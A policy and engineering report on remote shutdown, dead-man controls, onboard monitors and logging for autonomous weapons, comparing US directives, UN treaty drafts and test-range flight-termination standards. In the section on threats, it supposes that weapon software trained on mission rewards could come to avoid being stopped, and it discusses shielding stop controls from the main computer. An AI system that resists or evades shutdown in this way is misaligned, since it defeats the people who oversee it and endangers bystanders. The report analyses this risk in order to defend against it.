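# Remote shutdown, dead-man controls and tamper-resistant logs for autonomous military systems

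## What stopping and observing an autonomous weapon involve

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This definition follows the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers both ship-mounted guns that fire on incoming missiles and drones that search an area for vehicles and dive on the ones they find. A stop control is any device or procedure that ends or suspends the weapon's operation. The "kill switch", a button that a person presses, is one of several kinds. It is of little use unless someone can also see what the weapon is doing.

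An autonomous weapon may look identical to a remotely piloted drone from the ground, but it picks its own target. A remotely piloted drone depends on a person who watches the video, steers and decides whether to fire. If the radio link drops, the attack normally ends because that person can no longer control the drone. An autonomous weapon already carries what it needs to finish the attack, so it continues without the link unless its designers built in a different response.

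Davison explains in *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, written for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), that after a person activates the weapon, sensors and software trigger the strike. ICRC (2026) concludes that the user therefore cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will hit, or exactly when or where. This uncertainty is the practical reason for wanting a way to observe the weapon and stop it.

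The limits of the category are less obvious. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) adopted a report with a working characterisation on 4 September 2026. The transcript also records the chair's statement, shortly before the adoption, that whether a system fits the wording depends on what it can do, whatever its designers intended. He also distinguished two ways of giving a weapon its targets. If the planners have picked out a particular enemy formation, they have chosen a specific group of targets. If they have named only a class of object, and the system works out which members to attack, the weapon counts as autonomous.

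Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out that the usual definition is broad enough to cover missile interceptors and even landmines. They also add the words "if properly functioning", because a rule about systems that "can" select and engage targets would, read strictly, no longer apply to a weapon that has malfunctioned. The added words matter for stop controls because a malfunctioning weapon is the one that people most want to stop.

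### Four ways a stop can come about

In a commanded stop, an authorised person sends a signal to stop the weapon. Someone has to notice that something is wrong, decide to act and transmit the signal. The receiver then has to check that the signal is genuine and cut the engine, lock the weapon or turn the vehicle round. All of this has to happen before the weapon does harm. A drone flying at 50 metres per second covers half a kilometre in the ten seconds that a person might need to look at a screen and decide. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* proposes designing and using autonomous systems at human speed, so that people can still intervene. Even then, the signal has to arrive, and a drone that flies without a radio link cannot receive a stop signal by radio.

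A dead-man control reverses the logic. The weapon keeps running only while a regular signal, the heartbeat, keeps arriving, and silence brings the stop. What follows the silence is often a lost-link routine, the preset behaviour of an uncrewed vehicle when its control link fails: return, loiter, land or end the flight. (A routine that tells the vehicle to carry on with the attack is no stop control at all.)

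It is hard to choose how much silence a dead-man control should tolerate before it trips. Suppose a weapon expects one heartbeat a second and radio noise wipes out one in ten at random. A control that trips after three misses in a row would trip about three times an hour. One that waits for six would trip about once in 300 hours, but it would add three seconds in which nobody has control. In practice, the longer wait prevents fewer false trips than this arithmetic suggests, because hills and jammers can silence a link for minutes.

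An independent monitor is a simple onboard program, separate from the main software, that takes over or stops the system when it crosses a limit, such as a map boundary, a maximum speed or a minimum height. It works without a human operator or a communications link. Its advantage is simplicity, because engineers can test a small program far more thoroughly than a large one. But it enforces only the limits someone thought to specify, so it would not stop a weapon that stays within them and attacks the wrong truck. And if the monitor and the main computer get their position from the same satellite receiver, a false position affects both.

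Some equipment fits more than one of these categories. A flight termination system, for example, is separate from the flight computer and can end a flight on a person's command or by preset rules.

The last way to stop a weapon is built-in expiry. A munition can blow itself up after a set time (self-destruct), switch off its fuze (self-neutralization) or stop working when a part such as its battery runs out (self-deactivation). All three appear among the measures in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft by the UN expert group. Expiry works without a radio link or any action by the operator. But expiry is set before launch, so a thirty-minute timer will not stop the weapon in time if a school bus enters the area in the second minute.

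### Why "off" can be dangerous

Stopping a machine puts it into another condition, which has to be tolerable. Engineers call the condition in which a stopped system does the least harm its "safe state", and this differs between kinds of vehicle.

| System | Usual safe state | How "off" can do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | On the ground at a preset place, or down where nobody lives | Cutting the engines over a town drops the aircraft on it |
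| Boat | Engine off and weapons locked, at anchor or adrift | It drifts into a shipping lane or into enemy hands |
| Ground vehicle | Brakes on, motor off, weapon locked | It blocks a road, or strands the troops who were sheltering behind it |
| Loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds a target, then dives into it) | Away from the target with the fuze safe, then a crash or self-destruction over empty ground | A live warhead may lie where it fell |
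| Mine | Fuze permanently dead, preferably with the explosive gone | People who find it cannot tell by looking whether it is dead |

Weapons that defend people are harder to fit into such a table. An automatic gun that protects a ship against missiles is least harmful when it is not firing, but once missiles arrive, stopping it may result in the crew's deaths. The safe state can also change within a single flight. A loitering munition that is still circling can break off and fly to an empty area, but in the last second of its dive the only choice left may be whether the warhead explodes.

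Controls differ in what they stop. One may block firing but leave the aircraft flying, while another ends the flight. Blocking only the firing is usually safer over a populated area, but it leaves an armed aircraft in the air, controlled by software that someone has just had reason to distrust.

### Live telemetry and the stored log

Health telemetry is live data that the system sends to people or machines outside it about its own state, such as its position, fuel, operating mode, faults and perhaps the target it is tracking. Without this data, nobody knows that a stop is needed. It also confirms that a stop took effect, which cannot be assumed just because the command was sent.

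People depend more on telemetry as their role in an attack shrinks. US targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that humans remain in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. If systems like those in the doctrine are used, however, the person monitoring them will know only what the data feed contains.

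In war, a vehicle that transmits telemetry gives away its position, and an enemy who jams the command link may well jam the telemetry too. Without telemetry, the operator can't tell whether the weapon has crashed, has stopped as ordered, or is still flying.

A history log records what the system sensed, decided and did, so that investigators can learn why a weapon struck a particular object. With an ordinary weapon, they can ask the person who chose the target. But the person using an autonomous weapon may have chosen only an area and a class of objects, so investigators need the log, if it survives, to explain the rest. Outsiders often have no such record, and News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information does not always establish how far humans took part in individual attacks.

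A munition destroys any log it carries when it detonates, and a crashed drone may leave its memory with the enemy. Sending copies of the log by radio during the flight solves both problems, but operators may want to avoid transmitting.

The record also has to be protected from deliberate changes by people or software. A tamper-resistant log is hard to alter, while a tamper-evident log makes any alteration detectable, though an attacker may still be able to ruin it. Neither property makes the entries true. If a sensor misidentifies a tractor as a tank, even a perfectly protected log will record a tank.

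### What a safeguard may have to withstand

Faults, such as a broken wire, a flat battery or a programming mistake, are the mildest threat because they do not adapt to defenses. A second receiver protects well against a part wearing out, but two receivers with the same programming mistake will fail together.

An outside intruder does adapt. Duplicate receivers give no protection against someone who can forge the stop command, because the forged command works on both. Cryptography protects against forgery by letting the receiver check that a command came from a key holder. It does not protect against jamming, because a jammer does not need to forge a command.

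Cryptography relies on keeping keys secret, but an enemy who captures a drone can open the case and examine the chips at leisure, and may extract the keys. If every drone of that type holds the same key, one captured drone may endanger the rest. Designers can give each drone its own key or make the chip erase its secrets when somebody opens it.

The system's own software is the hardest case because it is already on the inside. An attacker may have compromised it, for example through a poisoned update. Even without an attacker, the software may pursue a goal that a stop would frustrate. This requires no malice or self-awareness. If training rewards a system for reaching its targets, a stopped mission gets no reward, so behaviour that happens to avoid stops scores better. A strong password on the radio link does not protect against such software. Protection depends on whether the main computer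 can reach the stop control, its power supply, or the telemetry people use to judge whether a stop is needed. Learning in the field adds another difficulty. Lundgren and Wood argue that systems able to alter their own program in real time almost certainly cannot go through the testing that lawful fielding requires.

Showing that a safeguard works against one of these threats does not show that it works against the others. The Department of Defense groups many of them under the single word "failure", including malfunctions, coding errors, jamming, cyber-attack and infiltration of the supply chain. That is sensible for a policy document, but anyone reading a claim that a stop control is "reliable" needs to know which threats it was tested against, since the claim may rest entirely on tests against heat and vibration.

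### Missed stops and false stops

A stop control can fail to stop the weapon when commanded to or when a preset limit requires it, which may kill bystanders. It can also stop the weapon when nobody wanted it to, which may lose an aircraft or leave soldiers without cover. If false stops happen often enough, crews will look for ways to disable the control.

Reducing missed shutdown commands tends to increase false stops, and vice versa. For example, two receivers might each miss one genuine command in 100 and trip by mistake on one flight in 1,000, with each failing independently of the other. If either receiver can end the flight alone, a genuine command fails only when both miss it, which happens one time in 10,000, but false stops double to about one flight in 500. If both receivers must agree, false stops fall to one flight in a million, but about one genuine command in 50 fails.

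No setting of the device removes this conflict, and the best choice depends on what the weapon does. Under the Department of Defense's same definition of failure, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission, not never engaging a target. An enemy can cause either error. Jamming a commanded stop produces a missed stop, while jamming a dead-man control produces a false one, which may suit the enemy just as well.

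Unwanted stops are also easier to measure than missed stops, because they happen in ordinary operation and anyone with accurate flight records can count them. A missed stop can happen only when someone needs to stop the weapon, which is rare, so most evidence about missed stops has to come from tests.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Written requirements show what a government asked for, but not whether anyone built it. A qualification test shows whether a real device works under heat, vibration and radio noise. The result applies only to the conditions tested, and it takes many trials to show that a device is reliable. Thirty successful stops in thirty trials are still compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a failure rate of almost one in ten. When there are too few trials, engineers can estimate the failure rate of the whole device by combining the failure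 rates of its parts. This analysis often assumes that the parts fail independently, and the data on parts don't cover deliberate interference by an adversary.

A mathematical proof is conclusive about the design it describes, but it does not show that the device in the field matches that design. A prototype shows that a system can be built. In security experiments, a successful break-in establishes a weakness, but a failed attempt establishes little because the next team may be better. Formal models of whether a goal-pursuing system would permit its own shutdown derive their conclusions from assumptions about its goals and beliefs. Whether any real weapon satisfies those assumptions has to be tested empirically.

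Counts of failures in the field can give actual failure rates, provided that operators report every failure and the total number of flights is known. Accident reports explain causes, sometimes minute by minute, but only for the cases that an authority chose to investigate. Experience with civilian machines, which ICRC (2019) used to study human control over weapons, can also help, but it is more useful for understanding faults than enemy action, which civilian operators seldom face. Combat provides evidence about enemy action, but outsiders see mostly wreckage and the video that one side chose to release, and neither army has much reason to publish its failures.

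## What governments have required in writing

Two public documents show how governments word a requirement that an autonomous weapon can be stopped. One is the US directive from which this report takes its definition. It was issued in 2012, has been revised once, and binds American forces. The other is the UN expert group's non-binding draft, which came out of three years of talks among the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. These texts prove only intentions, but their exact wording matters because a manufacturer can satisfy a loose requirement with a very weak stop control.

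### The US directive, clause by clause

The Department of Defense issued the current version of Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapon systems, in January 2023 to replace the one from November 2012. Both versions distinguish autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected.

| Subject | Department of Defense, 2012 | Department of Defense, 2023 |
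|---|---|---|
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| If the weapon cannot keep to the limits | Terminate, or "seek" operator input before continuing | Terminate, or "obtain" operator input before continuing |
| Deactivation | Clear procedures for operators to deactivate system functions | The same, plus an ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour |
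| Lost communications | A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform must not start choosing its own targets | No separate rule |
| Protection | Anti-tamper mechanisms and information assurance | Anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity |
| Observation | "Traceable" feedback on system status | "Transparent" feedback on system status, and technologies that relevant personnel can audit |

The limits on time and area can work much like a dead-man control. Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition to search ten square kilometres for twenty minutes. If the time runs out or the target leaves the area, the munition must break off or get an operator's approval to continue. The change from "seek" to "obtain" matters when the radio is dead. Read literally, the 2012 wording would let a weapon request input, receive no reply and carry on. Under the 2023 wording, it must end the engagement if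 it receives no reply.

But this happens only when a weapon reaches its time or area limit. A munition with a 20-minute limit that loses contact in the second minute may go on attacking for the other eighteen if it stays inside its area. The department sets no maximum for either limit, since both depend on what commanders and operators intend. It also doesn't specify what an armed drone should do after it breaks off an attack.

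The deactivation clause requires designers to give trained operators clear procedures to activate and deactivate "system functions", which could mean switching off only the target search while the drone flies on. It sets no deadline and does not require the procedure to work after launch. The 2023 version goes further by including the department's 2020 ethical principles for AI. Under the "governable" principle, the department will build in an ability to disengage or deactivate systems already in use when they behave in unintended ways. The principle does not specify whether a person, an independent monitor or the main software would do this. It also covers only AI, so it would not apply to an older weapon that selects targets by a simple fixed rule.

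The directive's glossary sets a stricter standard for "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons, whose design must let operators intervene and end an engagement, even after a failure, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The department does not require supervision for every autonomous weapon, but encourages it by exempting supervised weapons from a special review by senior officials if they only defend certain things, such as a staffed base or a crewed ship, against incoming objects. In 2012 this exemption applied only if people were at the installation or on board the platform. Since 2023 it has also covered the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

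The old rule on lost communications applied only to semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. If the link failed, such a weapon was allowed to finish an attack on a target that an operator had already selected, but not to select new targets itself. That limit would make little sense for an autonomous weapon, which is designed to select targets without an operator.

The department dropped the rule in 2023, but the practical change is smaller than it looks in the table. A semi-autonomous weapon is now exempt from the senior review only if none of its modes is meant to be autonomous. A drone designed to start choosing targets when its link fails therefore needs the review. Under the 2012 version, senior officials could already approve a weapon that fell outside the rule. Neither the 2012 nor the 2023 version requires a lost-link routine.

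### Tampering, audit and who checks

The department requires stronger protection where an unintended engagement or an intruder could cause more harm. Its 2012 wording addressed intruders taking control of the weapon. The 2023 wording is broader and covers unauthorised parties "interfering with the operation of the system", which includes an enemy who jams a stop command without taking control of the weapon.

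The directive does not define anti-tamper mechanisms but refers designers to other instructions, including "Technology and Program Protection to Maintain Technological Advantage". That title suggests the aim is to keep American technology out of other people's hands, which is different from keeping a stop control working. The directive does not require designers to put the stop control beyond the reach of the weapon's main software. It does require testing to include an analysis of unexpected emergent behaviour, which might reveal software that interferes with a stop but would not prevent the interference.

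Since 2023, designers have had to use technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can understand, audit and explain. An audit needs records, but the directive does not mention a flight recorder or a history log. Its principle of traceability covers methods, data sources and design documents, from which an investigator could learn how engineers built the AI but not what a particular drone did on a particular day. The department collects data from systems after their initial operational testing, as its director of testing decides. Those data could include combat logs, but the directive does not specify what they should contain or how to protect them.

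Two rounds of senior review help enforce the requirements. Before formal development, three officials verify that the system is designed to observe the limits on time and area and to terminate or obtain input as required. Before fielding, officials verify that operators have clear procedures for deactivating the system, that testing has covered realistic enemy action, and that engineers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive these reviews in cases of urgent military need.

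Outsiders can learn what officials must look for, but the directive does not require officials to publish their reviews. It also gives no figure for how often a stop must work, and it leaves reliability thresholds to the under secretary for research and engineering. Range safety standards for test flights are much more specific. The department's language has also become more cautious. In 2012 it wrote that testing and training would "ensure" that weapons had the required properties, while in 2023 it wrote that they would give "sufficient confidence".

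### The revision ordered in June 2026

The 2023 wording may change. In early June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of Bloomberg's report on US targeting doctrine. The deadline fell in early September. At the end of that month the Pentagon had still not published a new version, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian article relaying *Washington Post* reporting. The 2023 directive was therefore still the latest public statement of US requirements.

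There are only hints about the direction of the revision. NDTV reported a warning in the April 2026 targeting doctrine that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Outside the government, Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the existing definitions over replacing them. The definitions matter because they determine which weapons need senior review. For stop controls, the most important change would be from "obtain" back to "seek", which would again let a weapon continue past its limits after an unanswered request.

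### The deactivation clause in the UN draft

The 18 December 2025 draft from the UN Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) provides that states should ensure that autonomous weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or" contain a mechanism for self-destruct, self-deactivation or self-neutralization (section III, paragraph 7D).

The "and/or" makes a remote stop optional. A munition with no radio receiver would arguably comply if its fuze went dead when a small battery ran out after an hour, even though nobody could call it off during that hour. "Timely" applies only to deactivation, so a state that chooses the other option never has to meet it. A state that chooses deactivation has no guidance on whether "timely" means two seconds or ten minutes.

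The looser wording is defensible. Ordinary radio barely penetrates seawater, so a submerged vehicle may be unable to receive a command, and an interceptor missile may fly for only a few seconds. An enemy could also forge or jam a remote stop command. If the experts had written "and", they would have ruled out weapons that only built-in expiry can practically stop. They could have required a commanded stop for weapons that carry a receiver anyway, and expiry for the rest, but the December draft does not distinguish between them.

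Other points in the same list partly make up for this. Under 7B, states should limit how long a weapon operates, where, against which types of target, and how many autonomous engagements it can carry out. A strict limit of one engagement in ten minutes would reduce the harm that a missing remote stop could cause. Under 7C, the system should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including through real-time learning. If the time limit counts as a mission parameter, the software should not be able to extend it significantly without human intervention. 7C comes closer than anything in the US directive to protecting a stop control from the system itself, although it does not mention the control's wiring, power supply or code.

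The draft says states "should" take all these measures, but it uses "must" for what follows an attack. States must have effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that may involve violations of the law of war, and to act on them. The draft does not require weapons to carry a recording device, so a state could set up a competent investigating body and still have no history log for it to examine. Because the mechanisms are internal, the state would also be investigating its own forces.

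### The changes of September 2026

The experts' text kept changing until the last night. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a draft final report from July, a revised draft from 3 September, and the adopted report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. According to *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report in The Express Tribune, 128 countries agreed to the adopted text.

According to Adevărul's retelling of a *Washington Post* report, the United States and Russia pressed for changes for about fifteen hours on the final day, with the UN's cameras off and campaigners out of the room. The deleted provisions included a requirement that the weapons work predictably and safely, a reference to ethical considerations, and a rule that a person verify targets identified by AI before a strike. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria complained of "important paragraphs deleted"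 and of fundamental changes that a few delegations had introduced at the last minute, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

It is unclear from these accounts whether the deactivation clause survived. Adevărul does not name it among the deletions, but gives only examples. By July the measures on human control were in paragraph 36, and ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls for keeping points (a) to (d) of that paragraph, without naming deactivation. On the last day Turkey's delegate mentioned point (d) in connection with mission parameters, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. In December mission parameters had been point C and deactivation point D, so the drafters had at least rearranged the list. The December list had also included the reference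 to ethical considerations. The chair told the preparatory meeting that the adopted report still specified how states exercise control and judgement, along with "relevant measures", but he did not list the measures. Anyone citing an international agreement on deactivation should therefore quote the adopted report, not the December draft.

Another change to paragraph 36 replaced "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgment", so the word "human" no longer describes the control. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece said it preferred the original but could accept the new order because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. Without that clarification, a government could argue that a timer or an onboard monitor supplied all the control required.

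The prospects for record-keeping are similarly uncertain. The July draft required "traceability" in how the weapons operate, along with predictability, reliability and explainability, and the ICRC noted this with approval. This was the closest the experts came to requiring a history log. According to another United Nations transcript, one delegation said during the September session that it was hard to agree on terms with separate technical meanings. It cared more that a system be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement. In the chair's later summary, the requirement was that people can understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects. A state could meet that requirement before launch, through good manuals and training, without keeping any record of an attack.

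### The Review Conference and the positions behind it

The CCW's Review Conference, held every five years, ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026. It gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether to make it a binding protocol, Anews reported. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the parties settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the way to a binding instrument was "still open". The CCW therefore still has no dedicated protocol on how to make an autonomous weapon stoppable.

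RTS reported that most countries wanted a binding agreement and that the United States and Russia opposed it. According to the United Nations transcript of the September preparatory meeting, Russia had called human control an important part of complying with the law of war, but it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted states to choose the "forms and methods" of control themselves. Under that approach, one state could fit a remote stop and another could rely on a timer. The US State Department did not comment to the *Washington Post* on the changes it had sought. The Pentagon already requires deactivation procedures, so American opposition to a treaty is not opposition to off-switches. Without a treaty, though, the Pentagon can change that requirement on its own.

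China supported further rules within the convention, by consensus, in a short statement at the same meeting. It did not mention deactivation there.

Turkey's delegate said before the report's adoption that the text should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" over a weapon at every phase of its use, according to the United Nations transcript. That reading is compatible with a stop control, because a person can have the power to stop a weapon without steering it, but also with a weapon that nobody can reach after launch. Turkey also said that the text did not rule out autonomous functions, including self-protection, within parameters that a person had approved earlier, and did not oblige states to share source code or training data. The last point would limit what foreign investigators could demand after an incident.

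Supporters of a treaty wanted a faster timetable. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). They blamed earlier delays on states that exploit the convention's consensus rule, under which a single objection can block a decision. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states, 66 of them parties to the convention, that had said by August they were ready to negotiate on the experts' text. Austria warned in September that another mandate only to discuss the subject would not resolve the outstanding issues.

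The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted states to negotiate a binding instrument in 2027, and it proposed adding two provisions to the July draft. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The other would restrict all other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Neither provision concerns deactivation. The ICRC gave the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use before the strike. The limit on targets would protect the bus without any radio link to the weapon.

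## Shutdown by command or by an onboard monitor: standards and qualification tests

American test ranges set a figure for how often a stop control has to work, which neither the US directive nor the UN draft does. Range safety staff must be able to end the flight of a new missile or drone before it reaches a town. The detailed requirements for the equipment are mainly in the Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), which military test ranges wrote with NASA, the Department of Energy and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). SSC, the company that runs Sweden's Esrange rocket range, also follows the standard with minor changes, according to its *Esrange FTS Range Approval Process*.

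These rules protect the public during tests. They apply only on test ranges, when a range's safety office decides that a vehicle needs a flight termination system. A weapon that passed its tests with such a system may be used in combat without one.

### From the decision to the end of the flight

A safety officer on the ground follows the vehicle on tracking displays and receives data about its condition. The officer works for the range, while the vehicle belongs to the team testing it. Range staff operate the termination console because the owner has an expensive prototype to lose. The owner may not activate the termination system without the range staff's approval.

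If the vehicle heads for a protected area, the officer sends two coded radio commands. The first arms the system and the second ends the flight. The receiver must ignore the second unless it has already accepted the first, so a burst of noise that resembles one command cannot end the flight. The signal must also be at least 12 decibels stronger than the receiver needs, or about sixteen times the power. This margin must hold over 95 per cent of the directions from which the signal could arrive, because a vehicle out of control may have any side turned towards the transmitter.

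The command normally reaches two onboard receivers. Each has its own battery, cables and connectors, although they may share a passive part such as an antenna. The terminate signal goes directly from the receiver to the device that triggers the final action.

That action depends on the vehicle. On a solid-fuel rocket, a charge can cut open the motor casing to release the pressure and stop the thrust, but it must not detonate the propellant. Valves can shut off liquid fuel. For aircraft, the Range Commanders Council suggests that moving the control surfaces to prevent gliding may be better than using explosives. The termination must be irrevocable whatever the method.

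Most ranges accept a delay of up to 250 milliseconds between the start of the command and the final action. A drone flying at 50 metres per second covers 12.5 metres in that time, far less than it covers while a person decides. Ranges therefore have to add the officer's reaction time and the tracking delay to the equipment's delay when working out how close to a town a vehicle may fly.

An irrevocable crash is a reasonable safe state on a range because staff have cleared the ground below, which a commander can rarely do on a battlefield.

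### Why it shares so little with the flight computer

A failed flight computer cannot be trusted to terminate the flight. The Range Commanders Council therefore requires that no failure elsewhere in the vehicle can prevent termination, and that the termination system has its own primary power. Its wiring may connect to other systems for a few purposes, such as arming, sending telemetry and shutting down the engine. Any other shared function needs specific approval.

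Termination circuits must not contain a fuse that could disable them during an errant flight. A fuse protects equipment by breaking the circuit, but at that point saving the equipment is no longer the aim. Where possible, engineers mount duplicate parts far apart and in different orientations, so that one blow is less likely to break both.

For a remotely piloted aircraft with an autopilot, the Council accepts one independent termination path plus a terminate command on the ordinary control link. The independent path has priority, and the ordinary link must not be able to override it or make it fail. An aircraft that pilots itself must have a dedicated radio link for termination. This requirement is stricter than the UN draft, under which a timer could replace the remote stop. A range can still accept a different design if it judges that the design meets the same safety requirement.

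The separation has some gaps. Once a rocket can no longer reach a populated area, its termination system may be switched off, or "safed", and onboard equipment may do this automatically. That equipment must tolerate any single fault and wait until at least two different conditions hold, such as elapsed time and altitude. The Council's software rules expressly cover guidance computers that contain safing code, so a guidance computer may help switch off the system that monitors it. Requiring two conditions gives good protection against a broken sensor. If the flight software itself might misreport them, at least one should come from an instrument that the software cannot alter.

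Designers already take a similar precaution with systems that arm after launch. The guidance computer may not send the arming signals unless it meets the same qualification standard as the termination system and is subject to the same controls on design changes.

Software in the termination system must have no hidden functions, and independent reviewers must check it before production. Engineers must also consider what happens if a hardware fault corrupts it, such as a single flipped bit in memory or a broken component that floods the processor with random data.

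### Onboard rules instead of a command

An autonomous flight termination system decides when to end a flight, using rules that engineers load beforehand. It gets the vehicle's position and speed from satellite navigation or from inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation, and checks them against set limits. It must end the flight if the vehicle exceeds a limit, behaves erratically or starts to break up. Under a typical rule, the system calculates where the wreckage would land if the flight ended immediately, and ends the flight before that point crosses a set line on the map.

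An independent onboard monitor needs neither a radio link nor a quick human reaction, so it still works when the vehicle flies beyond the reach of the range's transmitters or the command link is jammed. Autonomous weapons are most useful in these same conditions. Such a monitor could enforce the US directive's limits on time and area without relying on the targeting software.

Shutdown by an onboard monitor gives up the officer's judgement. An officer who learns that a fishing boat has entered the danger area can act on it, while an onboard rule covers only what its designers anticipated. The system may also end a good flight or allow a bad one to continue if its position data are wrong.

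The Range Commanders Council therefore requires at least two independent tracking sources. If one of them is an inertial unit shared with the vehicle, the system must check it against an independent source after every critical event in the flight. Gaps in tracking may last no longer than three seconds, during which the drone in the earlier example would travel 150 metres and a missile flying at 1,000 metres per second would travel 3 kilometres. Engineers must be able to verify remotely that the correct software and limits are on board, and to feed in a simulated flight while the system is in its final configuration.

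Even with these precautions, an autonomous system may replace the radio command only with specific approval for each mission, vehicle and range. Without that approval, it can still supplement the command. ISO's 2021 standard for space launches, *Space systems — Safety requirements — Part 3*, likewise covers both externally controlled and onboard automatic termination.

Ranges treat false stops more leniently than missed ones. If a single failure could end a flight by mistake, the vehicle's owner can accept the risk of losing the mission, provided that the design protects people and property. Designers can also reduce false stops by linking the two receivers, so that a low battery or lost signal on one side ends the flight only if the other side also detects a problem. The link must not block a genuine command, which either receiver can act on alone. In combat, an owner cannot simply accept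 the risk of a false stop on behalf of the soldiers who rely on the weapon.

### Which vehicles need one

The Range Commanders Council's *Range Safety Criteria for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2018) helps a range commander decide whether an experimental uncrewed aircraft may fly. It is advisory and does not cover aircraft that already have an airworthiness certificate. The simplest way to meet the safety criteria is to keep the aircraft over unpopulated land. If the aircraft might leave that area, the range can require an independent termination system and must also check that any automatic "fly home" routine would keep the aircraft inside the permitted airspace. Where people live below the route, the expected number of casualties must be less than one per million flight hours.

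A termination system is one safeguard among several, and the evidence a range requires can vary. For hardware, a range may ask for proof that the system meets the termination standard or another established reliability standard, or for test results combined with either in-flight monitoring or a preflight check. For software, the operator must show that an approved safety programme has analysed the hazards and that the resulting controls are in place.

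Ranges may relax the demand for extra safeguards as a design matures, which makes sense for an airframe that has flown the same way for years. But an autonomous aircraft's flight record reflects the software it was running, so the aircraft may need its safeguards again after it receives a new targeting or navigation program.

The Range Commanders Council also warns that high-performance vehicles may exceed a range's capacity to provide an extra layer of safety. An aircraft on a long flight can travel beyond the reach of local termination transmitters. The Council's *Flight Safety System (FSS) for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) Operation* (2008) investigates alternatives to destroying uncrewed aircraft that do so over populated areas. It compares satellites for carrying the commands and analyses how often a connection through the telephone network would be available. Commands sent through a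 satellite and a telephone exchange depend on equipment that the range does not own.

For commercial launches, the FAA sets the standard according to the harm a failure could cause. FAA guidance in the Federal Register (2025) measures this harm as "conditional expected casualties", the average number of casualties if a particular failure happens. Under section 450.145 of the federal aviation rules, an operator who relies on ending the flight needs a "highly reliable" safety system if any reasonably foreseeable failure would cause more than one casualty per hundred occurrences. Between one per hundred and one per thousand, a less reliable system is enough. Because the measure assumes that the failure has happened, an operator cannot avoid the stricter rule by arguing that failure is unlikely.

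### What 0.999 at 95 per cent confidence means

A termination system on an American range must have a predicted reliability of at least 0.999 at 95 per cent confidence. This means that at most one stop in a thousand may fail, and that a system below this standard would have less than a one-in-twenty chance of producing evidence as strong as that presented.

Suppose engineers tried to show this by trials alone. A system that works 999 times in 1,000 has a probability of 0.999ⁿ of getting through n trials without a failure. To rule out anything worse, they need enough trials to bring that probability down to 0.05:

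0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,994.2

Testers would need 2,995 trials without a failure. If one trial failed, they would need about 4,740 in total. Since a real termination often destroys the vehicle, no ordinary test programme could afford this.

The figure therefore rests on analysis. An older FAA rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) required a statistically valid and accurate model of the system that accounted for single points of failure and for "sneak circuits", unintended electrical paths that can trigger or block an action. The Range Commanders Council also requires a reliability analysis, but considers the target met if the system complies with the council's rules on design, component tests and preflight checks. A manufacturer who advertises "0.999 reliability" on this basis has followed a demanding process but has not measured that success rate in actual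 stops.

The analysis depends heavily on its assumptions. For example, if two identical receiving chains fail independently and either one can end the flight, each can miss up to about one command in 32 and the pair will still reach a reliability of 0.999. Engineers could demonstrate that miss rate with only 94 flawless trials of a single chain.

But suppose that one command in 500 meets a fault that disables both chains at once, such as a programming mistake common to both. The pair will fail at a rate of at least two in 1,000 commands, however well each chain works otherwise. The 94 trials would also miss this fault about 83 per cent of the time. Most of the reduction from 2,995 trials to 94 came from assuming no shared faults, which is why the Council puts so much effort into separate power, separate mountings and independent software review.

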